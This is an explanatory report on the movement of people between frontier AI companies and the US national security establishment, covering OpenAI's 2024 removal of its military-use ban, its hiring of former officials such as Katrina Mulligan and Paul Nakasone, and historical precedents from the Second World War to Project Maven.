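# National security officials in AI companies and technology executives in the military reserve

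## Who moves between AI companies and the national security state

Since 2024 the American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have recruited retired generals, former intelligence officers and former Pentagon officials as directors, outside advisers and employees. In June 2025 the US Army also began swearing in current technology executives as part-time officers, and several people with long experience at technology firms now hold civilian posts in the Pentagon and the White House. During roughly the same years the AI companies dropped their objections to military work and began to compete for it. The main dispute is whether these moves caused that change or only coincided with it.

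### The companies and the government bodies

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarize documents or answer questions on most subjects without a separate product for each task. The main American examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Palantir, whose software helps armies and spy agencies search and combine their data, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, are often discussed alongside these companies but fall outside the definition. Their hiring of retired officers is also easier to explain, because both firms set out to sell to the government. OpenAI, by contrast, forbade military use of its products until January 2024.

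The government wants contact with frontier companies partly because it has few AI specialists of its own. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners inside and outside government, describes the government's AI teams as "typically small, overextended" and lacking the range of skills that a major AI crisis would demand. Most American experts in AI security work in companies, universities and research organizations. The study is about emergencies, so it does not show that the Pentagon needs technology executives to help it buy software.

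"National security state" is a loose term for the parts of the US government that fight, spy and advise the president on both. The largest is the department usually called the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025 and has a yearly budget of nearly $1 trillion. It includes the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, as well as Cyber Command, which fights on computer networks. It also includes two large intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is separate from the Pentagon. The staff of the National Security Council, in the White House, prepares the president's decisions on foreign and military policy, but the Council does not command troops or buy software. Its former members are useful to anyone who wants to know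 how those decisions are made. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department and hunts foreign spies inside the United States, also supplies recruits to AI companies.

These divisions can determine what a company has agreed to. According to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Title 10 of federal law generally governs military operations, including Cyber Command's work in support of them, while Title 50 generally governs covert action and intelligence gathering, including most of what the CIA and NSA do. The Defense Intelligence Agency works under both. When OpenAI revised a Pentagon contract in March 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under it, The Information reported. A former NSA director and a former Army official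 therefore bring knowledge of different customers that work under different laws.

### The routes, and the power each position carries

Former officials join a company's board, advisory council or staff. Directors have the most formal power because they vote, including on whether to appoint or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days and most of them left, as the Associated Press recalled in Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). The episode suggests that a board's vote has limited force against a popular chief executive.

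OpenAI has two boards. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board. The exception, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, votes on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Paul Christiano, who came to the Foundation's board from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the same status, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

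Kolter also chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which holds a good deal of the practical power. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board. The 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit authority, exercised through the committee, to demand that the company reduce a risk or halt a model's release. Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed releases, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has scrutinized the restructuring.

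Few companies have a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises it. Anthropic explained this role when Richard Fontaine, formerly of the National Security Council and the State Department, became a trustee. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not vote on the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in October 2026, shortly before the company listed its shares. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, including one that was vacant, so on that count the trustees could install a majority. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing for the listing that the founders hold a special share through which they will largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

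Advisers have no vote, so their influence depends on how much executives listen to them and how willing their former colleagues are to talk to them. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a council of eleven former senators and senior defense, intelligence and energy officials to help identify uses of AI in national security, deepen the company's partnerships with government and support industry standards (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI had made a looser arrangement in 2024, when it said it would consult Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, on safety (Carrier Management, 2024). Outsiders cannot easily observe how much influence such advisers have, so a council's membership is better evidence of whom the company wanted than of what the members did.

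Employees don't vote on the board either, but some of them negotiate contracts. Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships. When the company signed its contract for classified military networks in early 2026, she publicly answered questions about the wording and spoke of what the company had pursued "in our negotiations" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). An employee in that position can propose a clause, reject one and explain to colleagues why the compromise is tolerable. The chief executive can overrule her but not a director. But a board may see a contract only after its terms are settled, and The Information wrote that the next steps in the same dispute depended on "a handful of people" at the companies and the Pentagon.

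Technology executives can become part-time military officers through direct commission, in which the military appoints civilians at a rank based on professional experience rather than years of service. The Army used this process for Detachment 201, its reserve unit for technology executives, whose first four members became lieutenant colonels. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as senior advisors on "targeted projects". They can advise the Army while keeping their jobs at companies that sell to it. Other executives leave industry for civilian office, as Michael Kratsios did when he went from Scale AI, a firm that prepares data for AI systems, to become the president's science and technology adviser.

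Critics, and by now many neutral writers, use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people, in both directions, between government posts and the companies that the government buys from or regulates. The term carries an accusation because it suggests that people may return to the side they came from. An official who expects a job in industry may go easy on a future employer, and an executive who takes office may favor a past one. The term applies even if neither happens.

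Counts of people who move between AI companies and the national security state depend heavily on who is included. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The Project is a watchdog group that wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of high office. Its list is a fair guide to which companies recruit most from one administration. It is less suited to measuring ties to the military and the intelligence agencies, because it includes officials from the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments and omits everyone who served only under Donald Trump.

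### Four jobs for a former official

A former official can do at least four jobs for an AI company: win government customers, shape policy, oversee the company, and protect it from spies. News reports tend to group these jobs together, although they have different implications for whether the company is becoming a military supplier.

Mulligan's job is to win customers, which requires knowing which office has money, which form of contract is quickest and what a military lawyer will object to. Shaping policy means arguing for the laws, procurement rules and export controls that a company prefers, and often for a view of what AI means for national power. Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council, is head of national security policy at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Companies also spend money on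 lobbying to influence policy. The Revolving Door Project puts Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, excluding the fees of outside firms.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director who sits on OpenAI's board, is the obvious example of a former official in an oversight role. OpenAI (2024) placed him on its safety committee as a first priority. Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, a role that includes protecting the company from spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions his appointment and also covers Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies. A company whose models foreign governments want to steal would need someone like Mahairas even if it sold nothing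 to the Pentagon, so his appointment is poor evidence of military ambition.

One person can do several of these jobs, and outsiders mostly have only a title and a press release to judge by. Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, joined OpenAI in November 2026 as a "senior counselor". OpenAI said he would advise its leaders and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national security, and would help its teams understand what security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quoted Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who saw the appointment as part of a continuing effort to strengthen the company's business with government agencies. These accounts are compatible, because explaining to engineers what an army needs is advice and also most of a good salesperson's job.

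Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* (2025) goes further and treats all of the more than a dozen former officials at OpenAI as hires meant to help it profit from military spending. That reading explains Mulligan's job well but Mahairas's poorly. It also does not easily explain cases such as that of James Baker (a different person from Sasha Baker), who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, for a decade. Anthropic made him "strategist-in-residence" in May 2026 to lead its analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). Of the four jobs, his is probably closest to shaping policy. Federal agencies were then ending their use of Anthropic's products on the president's orders, so he had few immediate sales to make.

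### The defense turn and the question of cause

The defense turn is AI companies' shift, between 2023 and 2025, from forbidding or avoiding military work to seeking it. The shift is clearest in their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with their models. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons. By October, Lazzaro wrote in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), it was seeking uses it had forbidden a year earlier. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025. The turn therefore involved several decisions, and a company could take the Pentagon's money while still refusing some of what the Pentagon wanted.

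Other changes in the same period could each have moved a company toward military work even if it employed no former generals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* describes alarm in Washington over China's technical progress, years of Pentagon efforts to attract technology firms by loosening its purchasing rules, and a rise in venture capital investment in defense technology from about $27 billion in 2024 to about $49 billion in 2025. Nine AI firms that it examined had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

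Former officials may have persuaded AI companies to seek military work that the companies would otherwise have avoided. Or executives may have already decided to sell to the Pentagon and then hired people who knew how. A shared cause, such as rivalry with China, the need for revenue or the Pentagon's demand for AI, may also have led companies both to form ties with the national security state and to seek military work. In that case, both would have happened even if the former officials had changed nobody's mind.

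## Earlier exchanges of people between technology firms and the military, 1940 to 2022

American executives, a few of them in uniform, ran parts of a war effort more than eighty years before the Army created Detachment 201. The practice dates from 1917, when President Woodrow Wilson brought businessmen into new wartime agencies for a dollar a year. Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work, so the agencies paid the men a token salary to make them employees. Franklin Roosevelt revived the arrangement in 1940, and the dispute that followed over conflicts of interest resembles the current one over AI companies.

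### Businessmen on a dollar a year

Roosevelt's best-known recruit was William Knudsen, the president of General Motors (GM) and an expert in mass production. In 1940 Knudsen joined the National Defense Advisory Commission, which prepared industry for rearmament. Time's *PROCUREMENT* put the commission's staff at 400 to 500, including both dollar-a-year men and salaried employees. Knudsen brought in executives from carmakers, AT&T and U.S. Steel, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Century-Long History of Tapping Wall Street to Run the Government*. He gave up his post at GM that September. Other dollar-a-year men kept drawing salaries from the country's largest corporations, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

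At first the businessmen had limited power. The commission only advised, and Knudsen shared control of the Office of Production Management, which Roosevelt created in January 1941, with the labor leader Sidney Hillman as joint director (EBSCO, *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*). That changed within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a 1946 government history hosted by the online library ibiblio, the new War Production Board held all the president's powers over industry and raw materials, and its chairman, Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, exercised them alone. His staff decided which factories got scarce steel, copper and rubber, and could order companies to stop making civilian goods.

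Nelson had the authority to take over military purchasing too, but he left it with the Army and Navy. He told a Senate committee that he could not have recruited the men he wanted if the job had included power over contracts, because they would have exposed themselves to "great criticism". Most of the businessmen therefore never had to choose between their employer's bid and a rival's. But Nelson encouraged his ablest purchasing men to move to the Army's and Navy's buying offices, so the separation was not complete.

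On January 28, 1942, two weeks into the job, he described two further rules to the senators. Nobody from industry would make a decision involving his own company, and nobody would head the branch that dealt with the industry he had just left. The first is a form of recusal, an official's duty to take no part in matters that affect their financial interests. The second was stricter, and as a result many branches were headed by men who knew little or nothing about the industry in question, according to the history on ibiblio. The board also made its dollar-a-year men disclose their financial holdings and undergo background checks, Smithsonian magazine reports.

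Companies could still advise the board through more than 750 industry committees. Nelson gave the members no confidential information, made them pay their own expenses and excluded the paid staff of trade associations. Two other wartime agencies instead relied on the organized railroad and oil industries to run their own affairs.

The Senate committee, led by Harry Truman, was not satisfied. In June 1942 it concluded that such men could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", which in its view had probably slowed the production of arms, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Its best-known case was that of Robert Guthrie, a businessman on the board's staff who had resigned in March. Guthrie complained that factories making refrigerators, radios and carpets were converting to war work too slowly. Time's *U.S. At War* reported his view that dollar-a-year men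 in general were holding the conversion back. It also quoted the London Economist's remark that it was human nature for a businessman in a British government post to "see the pain more clearly than the necessity".

Events confirmed much of what Guthrie had said. The board's planning committee agreed with him on important points, the board began issuing many orders restricting civilian production, and many of the "business as usual" executives left. By April 21 Nelson could say that the conversion program would be complete by the end of May.

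Recusal could not have prevented the problem Guthrie described, because an executive who never ruled on his own company could still go easy on a whole industry out of sympathy or habit, without profiting himself. Two verdicts on the dollar-a-year men can therefore both be right. Smithsonian magazine found "hardly a whiff of scandal" in their record and credited them with an enormous output of arms, but it judged them by whether they had enriched themselves. Truman's committee also asked whether they saw the war's needs too much as their old colleagues did.

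### Two executives in uniform

Knudsen lost his job in January 1942, when Roosevelt abolished the Office of Production Management. *Financial History* (2012) describes him as blindsided. Some officials who valued his work urged the president to keep him, so Roosevelt made him a lieutenant general. The appointment took effect on January 28, the day Nelson explained his rules to the Senate. GM's *Retro Rides* calls Knudsen the only civilian ever to join the Army at such a high rank.

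Knudsen had less authority than his three stars suggested. The U.S. Air Force's *LIEUTENANT GENERAL WILLIAM SIGNIUS KNUDSEN* gives his title as Director of Production in the office of the under secretary of war, but Financial History describes his work as that of an "unofficial facilitator and troubleshooter". He neither owned the factories he visited nor bought from them, but he was useful because he knew how factories worked. In July 1944 he took charge of the large organization that handled supplies and services for the Army Air Forces, and he returned to industry on June 1, 1945.

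Knudsen left GM's presidency on September 3, 1940 (The Generals of WWII, *Knudsen, William Signius*), sixteen months before he became a general. His departure removed the conflict of holding two jobs, but it did not by itself settle what should happen to any GM shares he owned, or whether an officer who expected to return to industry might favor it.

David Sarnoff, the president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), is a closer precedent for Detachment 201. He had held a commission as a lieutenant colonel since 1924, according to RF Cafe's *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Promotion*, and he still led RCA during World War II. Detachment 201's first members also started as lieutenant colonels.

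According to Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?*, the Army called Sarnoff up three times. He served two brief periods in 1942, in Washington and Philadelphia. In March 1944 he went to the Allied headquarters in England, where he oversaw press communications and broadcasting for the invasion of France. After the landings he restored Paris's communications with London and New York, and in November the Army promoted him to brigadier general. Unlike Knudsen in 1942, he had a defined operational task that matched his civilian expertise.

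It also matched his company's business. New World Encyclopedia's *David Sarnoff* credits him with arranging extra radio circuits so that NBC, RCA's own network, could transmit news of the invasion. On that account, an officer made arrangements that benefited a company he ran, which Nelson's rule would have forbidden a civilian at the War Production Board to do. The circuits may have served rival broadcasters as well. The Army plainly needed someone who understood them, but Sarnoff's knowledge of them also created the conflict of interest.

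### The Pentagon returns to Silicon Valley

Dollar-a-year service faded after the war, and presidents tightened the ethics rules for the executives they still recruited. John F. Kennedy issued an order against using public office for private gain and persuaded Congress to pass new criminal laws on conflicts of interest. Lyndon Johnson required presidential appointees to file financial disclosures. An executive who wanted a senior government post increasingly had to reveal his investments and sometimes sell them.

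Meanwhile the technology industry lost interest in the military. Defense money had built much of Silicon Valley, but by the 1990s its newer companies could earn far more from consumers. Relations worsened in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the NSA had intercepted data from American technology firms. But the industry and the military never broke off relations completely. Apple publicly resisted giving the government a key to encrypted data, yet the Pentagon bought more than 200,000 of its devices between 2013 and late 2015, according to WIRED's *DoD Head Ashton Carter Enlists Silicon Valley to Transform the Military*.

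Ashton Carter, who became secretary of defense in February 2015 after a stint teaching at Stanford, made repairing this relationship a priority. In April he gave a speech at Stanford, the first such visit by a defense secretary in two decades, and announced an office near Google's headquarters that would look for useful companies and people. He also wanted career officers to spend several months inside technology companies, and engineers to take time out from their jobs to work on Pentagon projects. WIRED reported that the wider personnel plan had about 80 proposals, many of which needed approval from Congress, and could cost up to $1 billion a year.

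Carter was courting the technology industry before frontier AI companies existed; OpenAI was founded in December 2015. His plans are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon's demand for technology people predated these companies, and that China, software and a slow purchasing system were already reasons for it.

In March 2016 Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, and chose Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to chair it. The board could not sign contracts, but it gave a technology executive an official platform to argue for contracting rules that suited his industry. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Schmidt praised "other transactions" before a House committee in 2018 and, as the board's chair, recommended their use in 2019. These agreements bypass most of the standard contracting rules, and technology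 companies like them because they are fast. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. Schmidt was not solely responsible for the increase, since Congress had widened the authority before he spoke, and Palantir and investors also lobbied for it.

### Project Maven and the commission on AI

Google pulled back from military work in 2018 despite Schmidt's position. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and used AI to analyze video, at first to monitor the Islamic State. Thousands of employees protested when they learned of the contract. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew it, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

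Schmidt had given up the executive chairmanship that January, but he still sat on Alphabet's board and chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. Those ties did not keep Google in the project, because staff who could easily find other jobs had more influence on the decision than his connections in Washington. The revolt did less damage to Maven itself. Palantir, Anduril and Amazon Web Services continued the work, as did Anthropic in later years, and Maven became a permanent military program.

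Congress created a second channel in August 2018, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt chaired it too. His deputy was Robert Work, who had launched Maven as deputy secretary of defense. The fifteen members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division. While the commission deliberated, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

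Nelson's wartime rule against officials ruling on their own employers would hardly have applied to the commissioners, because they did not decide on any company's bid. Their advice on how much the government should spend on AI, and how quickly, affected the whole industry. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Schmidt drew the most criticism because he urged faster military adoption of AI while investing in AI startups through his venture capital firm. The argument for both the commission and the dollar-a-year men was that the people who understood the technology worked for the companies that sold it.

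The commission's final report, in March 2021, proposed a reserve corps of digital specialists. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The proposal used the military reserve's part-time schedule, but members would be civilians and could serve in many agencies. The Army later commissioned technology executives as officers instead.

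### Former officials at technology companies before the defense turn

People were also moving from the military to technology firms. In September 2020 Amazon appointed Keith Alexander, a retired general, to its board. Alexander had directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and was in charge when Snowden's disclosures appeared. Amazon was already doing national security work before he joined. It had won a large cloud contract from the CIA in 2013, and by 2020 it was in court over the loss of a $10 billion Pentagon contract to Microsoft.

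OpenAI's early ties developed in the opposite order. Will Hurd joined its board in May 2021, when the company had no military business. He had been a CIA officer for most of the 2000s and then a Republican congressman from Texas who worked on a national strategy for AI. A young company that expected regulation had an obvious use for a former legislator, though his intelligence career stands out more now. Hurd left in mid-2023, when he was running for president.

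Anna Makanju also arrived in 2021, to lead OpenAI's public policy work. She had worked on Russia at the National Security Council and advised Joe Biden on Europe when he was vice president, but she had since worked on policy at Facebook and SpaceX. That later experience makes her look more like a technology lobbyist than a guide to the Pentagon.

A third link ran through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Jason Matheny founded in 2019. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, and he sat on Schmidt's commission. Helen Toner, the center's director of strategy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. This link also has an explanation that has little to do with selling to the military. Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The foundation was the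 center's main funder and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Matheny was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and stepped down in December 2023, almost a year before the company announced its first defense partnership.

OpenAI had a former CIA officer and a national security scholar on its board for about two years while its rules still forbade military use. Both had left by the time it lifted the ban in January 2024, Toner in the shake-up that followed Sam Altman's brief dismissal. Any influence they had on that decision would have had to come from their time on the board. Makanju was still at the company and could have taken part in the decision directly.

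## OpenAI lifts its military ban and recruits former officials, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI began working with the Pentagon in 2023, while its usage policy still forbade military use. In August of that year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the military, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws in open-source code. Anyone may reuse such code, and much critical infrastructure depends on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped with the contest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

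This work was defensive and OpenAI's rivals had also joined it, so it is weak evidence that the company wanted to supply armies. But a branch of the Pentagon organized it, and OpenAI's rules made no exception for defensive projects.

### How firm the ban was

The ban was strict on paper. The policy prohibited "military and warfare" and, as a separate category, "high risk government decision-making". OpenAI could tell customers who broke the rules to change their products, and close their accounts after repeated or serious violations.

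Nobody outside the company knew whether it would do so. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that he expected his agency, which analyzes maps and satellite photographs for the armed forces and spy agencies, to use tools like ChatGPT. According to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), Sam Altman referred questions about this to a spokesperson, who replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to rule out military work, because its largest investor, Microsoft, had earned tens of billions of dollars from defense and intelligence work and was building OpenAI's models into its own products.

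### The edit of January 10, 2024

OpenAI rewrote the policy on January 10, 2024, without announcing it. The old text banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text dropped the words "military and warfare" and banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made the change public two days later. Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm the change.

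The old rule prohibited using ChatGPT for any military task, however harmless, while the new one allowed military uses that did not involve weapons or injury. The Information's examples were helping analysts interpret data and writing software. Some of this use had probably already begun, since The Intercept found customized versions of ChatGPT that suggested military staff were using it for paperwork.

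OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. A spokesman, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company had wanted a clearer, more readable document built on "universal principles" that people could remember. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the models to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and cited its work with DARPA.

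On January 16 the company told The Washington Times (2024) that under the old policy "it was not clear" whether such work counted as military and therefore broke the rules. The same day Anna Makanju, by then vice president of global affairs, said in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses they regarded as good. Her examples were the DARPA contest and early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

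OpenAI's wish to do national security work explains more of the change than its wish to make the policy readable, because a rewrite for readability could have kept three plain words. But the new rule also allowed much more than Makanju's examples required. OpenAI could have written exceptions for cybersecurity and veterans' health, but it removed the whole category instead. In its statements, OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision.

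Critics immediately noted how much latitude the new wording gave OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risks of military use in a 2022 paper written with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". She argued that this was a weaker standard because developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, expected OpenAI to support military operations while defining "weapons" narrowly enough to comply with its own rule. OpenAI's first partnership with a weapons maker, eleven months later, matched her prediction fairly well.

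### Katrina Mulligan and the contracts

OpenAI began recruiting former officials after it lifted its military ban. Its first national security hire, Katrina Mulligan, joined in February 2024, according to *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), an investigation for the news site The Lever.

Katrina Mulligan's last government job was chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the secretary of the Army. Biographies from the Blavatnik School of Government (2025), the Aspen Security Forum (*Katrina Mulligan*) and Sunnylands (*Katrina Mulligan*) all place that job after her post in the Pentagon office that oversees special operations. Burke instead stresses the special operations post, and an announcement of a talk she gave at Oxford in 2025, hosted by the Blavatnik School, introduced her by her title there, principal deputy assistant secretary of defense.

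The order of her posts has some bearing on what she could offer OpenAI. Burke quotes the military journalist Seth Harp, who thought her special operations contacts could help if the company sought work paid for from the classified budget. Neither Harp nor Burke reports such a contract. In her more recent post, she worked beside the civilian head of the whole Army, whose dealings with software companies are far more ordinary.

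Mulligan said in UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) that on a given day she might design guardrails for the use of OpenAI's technology, structure agreements with the Pentagon or negotiate their terms. She therefore helps both to win military customers and to decide what they may do with the technology. This could make the limits more realistic, since she knows how the customer works, but it also gives her a reason to accept a weaker limit when a stricter one would lose the contract. She has also declined to share the wording of the company's 2026 Pentagon contract, telling a critic who asked to see it that she was not obliged to do so, The Intercept (2026) reported.

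She explained her move from government by saying that companies had developed AI without the direct public involvement that shaped nuclear power and the internet. She said she had become convinced that the decade's most important national security decisions would be made "not in government but at AI companies". By her own account, given two years after the move, she came to change what an AI company did for the government as well as to sell its product.

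### Paul Nakasone and the safety committee

OpenAI's next recruits from the national security agencies arrived during a dispute over safety. Several leaders of the company's safety work had quit, and it had disbanded one of their teams. On May 28, 2024, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said the committee would consult two former cybersecurity officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce. Joyce, previously the NSA's cybersecurity director, already advised the company on security. He had no vote on the committee or the board.

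Two weeks later, on June 13, OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone had joined the board and would sit on the committee. Nakasone, a four-star general, had led the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 until he retired in February 2024. Federal cooling-off rules limit how soon a retired general may lobby his old department, but they do not bar him from joining a company's board.

OpenAI said it chose Nakasone to help protect it against attackers. It needed to defend the supercomputers used to train its models, its customers' data, and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the years of work behind it. OpenAI also hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. Its announcement did not mention military customers.

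Edward Snowden, whose leaks had exposed the NSA's surveillance in 2013, rejected this explanation the next day. There was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, he wrote, and he called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*, reported his warning that nobody should ever trust OpenAI or its products. He did not spell out the one reason, though he plainly meant surveillance. (Mulligan had been on the other side of that affair. In 2013 and 2014 she managed the government's response to Snowden's leaks from the National Security Council.)

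Stavroula Pabst made a broader case in Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*, published by a magazine that favors a restrained foreign policy. She saw the appointment as an example of the revolving door, and thought OpenAI was using public worry about AI safety to push it through. OpenAI's rules still forbade customers to use its models for communications surveillance, but Pabst doubted that the rule would hold with a former NSA director on the board. She also pointed to the money. Military and intelligence contracts with large technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had ceilings of at least $53 billion in total. (A contract ceiling is the most that a contract may pay, and the government often commits far less.)

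The committee's powers give some support to the company's account. When Nakasone joined, the committee, which included Altman, could only make recommendations to the full board. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI published the results on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and several fell within the expertise of a former head of Cyber Command. OpenAI would restrict the movement of sensitive information inside the company, hire more people to watch for attacks around the clock, and consider setting up a center for AI companies to share intelligence about threats.

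The September changes also strengthened the committee. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter became chair, with Nakasone and two other directors as members. Together with the full board, it could now delay a model's release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter would not say in November 2025 whether the committee had ever done so. He later testified that it had. According to Kolter, the committee's concerns included the security of model weights and the risk of an AI agent being tricked into leaking data.

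None of these powers would let Nakasone read customers' conversations or hand them to the NSA, and Snowden offered no evidence that he would try. Snowden also ignored half of the agency's job when he claimed there could be only one reason for the appointment. The NSA protects sensitive government networks as well as intercepting foreign communications, so a company that feared Chinese or Russian hackers had good reason to want someone who had fought them.

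But OpenAI could have had that knowledge without giving Nakasone a vote, through an arrangement like the one it already had with Joyce. A director can also take part in decisions that never come before the safety committee, such as whether the company should seek military business at all, and outsiders cannot see what Nakasone said or how he voted on such matters. The committee's remit is therefore a better answer to Snowden's criticism than to Pabst's, since her main worry was that the appointment would make military work seem normal. She predicted a "more militarized road" for OpenAI, and the company soon moved in that direction. Nakasone can hardly have set that direction as a director, though, because he was still running the NSA on the day OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare".

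He still appears to be a director. OpenAI listed him on the Foundation's board in June 2026, and The Information listed him among the company's directors in July. No one has reported his departure since.

### The policy hires of August 2024

Burke dates three more arrivals to August 2024. The most senior was Sasha Baker, who had been deputy under secretary of defense for policy and, for a time, acting under secretary, the Pentagon's top policy job, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*. Earlier she was deputy chief of staff to Ashton Carter, the defense secretary who had tried to bring Silicon Valley back to military work.

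Baker became OpenAI's head of national security policy and still held the post in April 2026. That month, Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported her view that the defense workforce would have to change if humans were to keep making the final decisions. Her department deals with the dangers of AI as well as its military uses. OpenAI's *National Security Risk Mitigation Lead, Global Affairs*, a job advertisement for a post under her, described work with governments, including joint tests of what the models could do, on the risk that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Baker may well influence which military uses OpenAI considers acceptable, but there is no public evidence that she can approve a contract.

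By July 2025, Morgan Dwyer was OpenAI's head of policy operations and led the drafting and coordination of its public policy positions, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025). In her last government job, she was chief strategy officer of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department program that subsidizes semiconductor plants in the United States. She managed a team of more than 50 people there and directed the construction of a $39 billion investment portfolio. Before that, she handled national security in the White House science office, and she had also worked on military research at the Pentagon.

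Benjamin Schwartz came from the same semiconductor program. He had advised the secretary of defense's office on terrorism and South Asia under Barack Obama. Burke says that OpenAI hired both him and Dwyer to support the building of data centers and other infrastructure. Little else is public about Schwartz's role or authority. Companies that build data centers need land, electricity, chips and government permits. Experience with a large industrial subsidy program was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI than past work at the Pentagon, so counting the two as military hires emphasizes the less relevant part of their careers.

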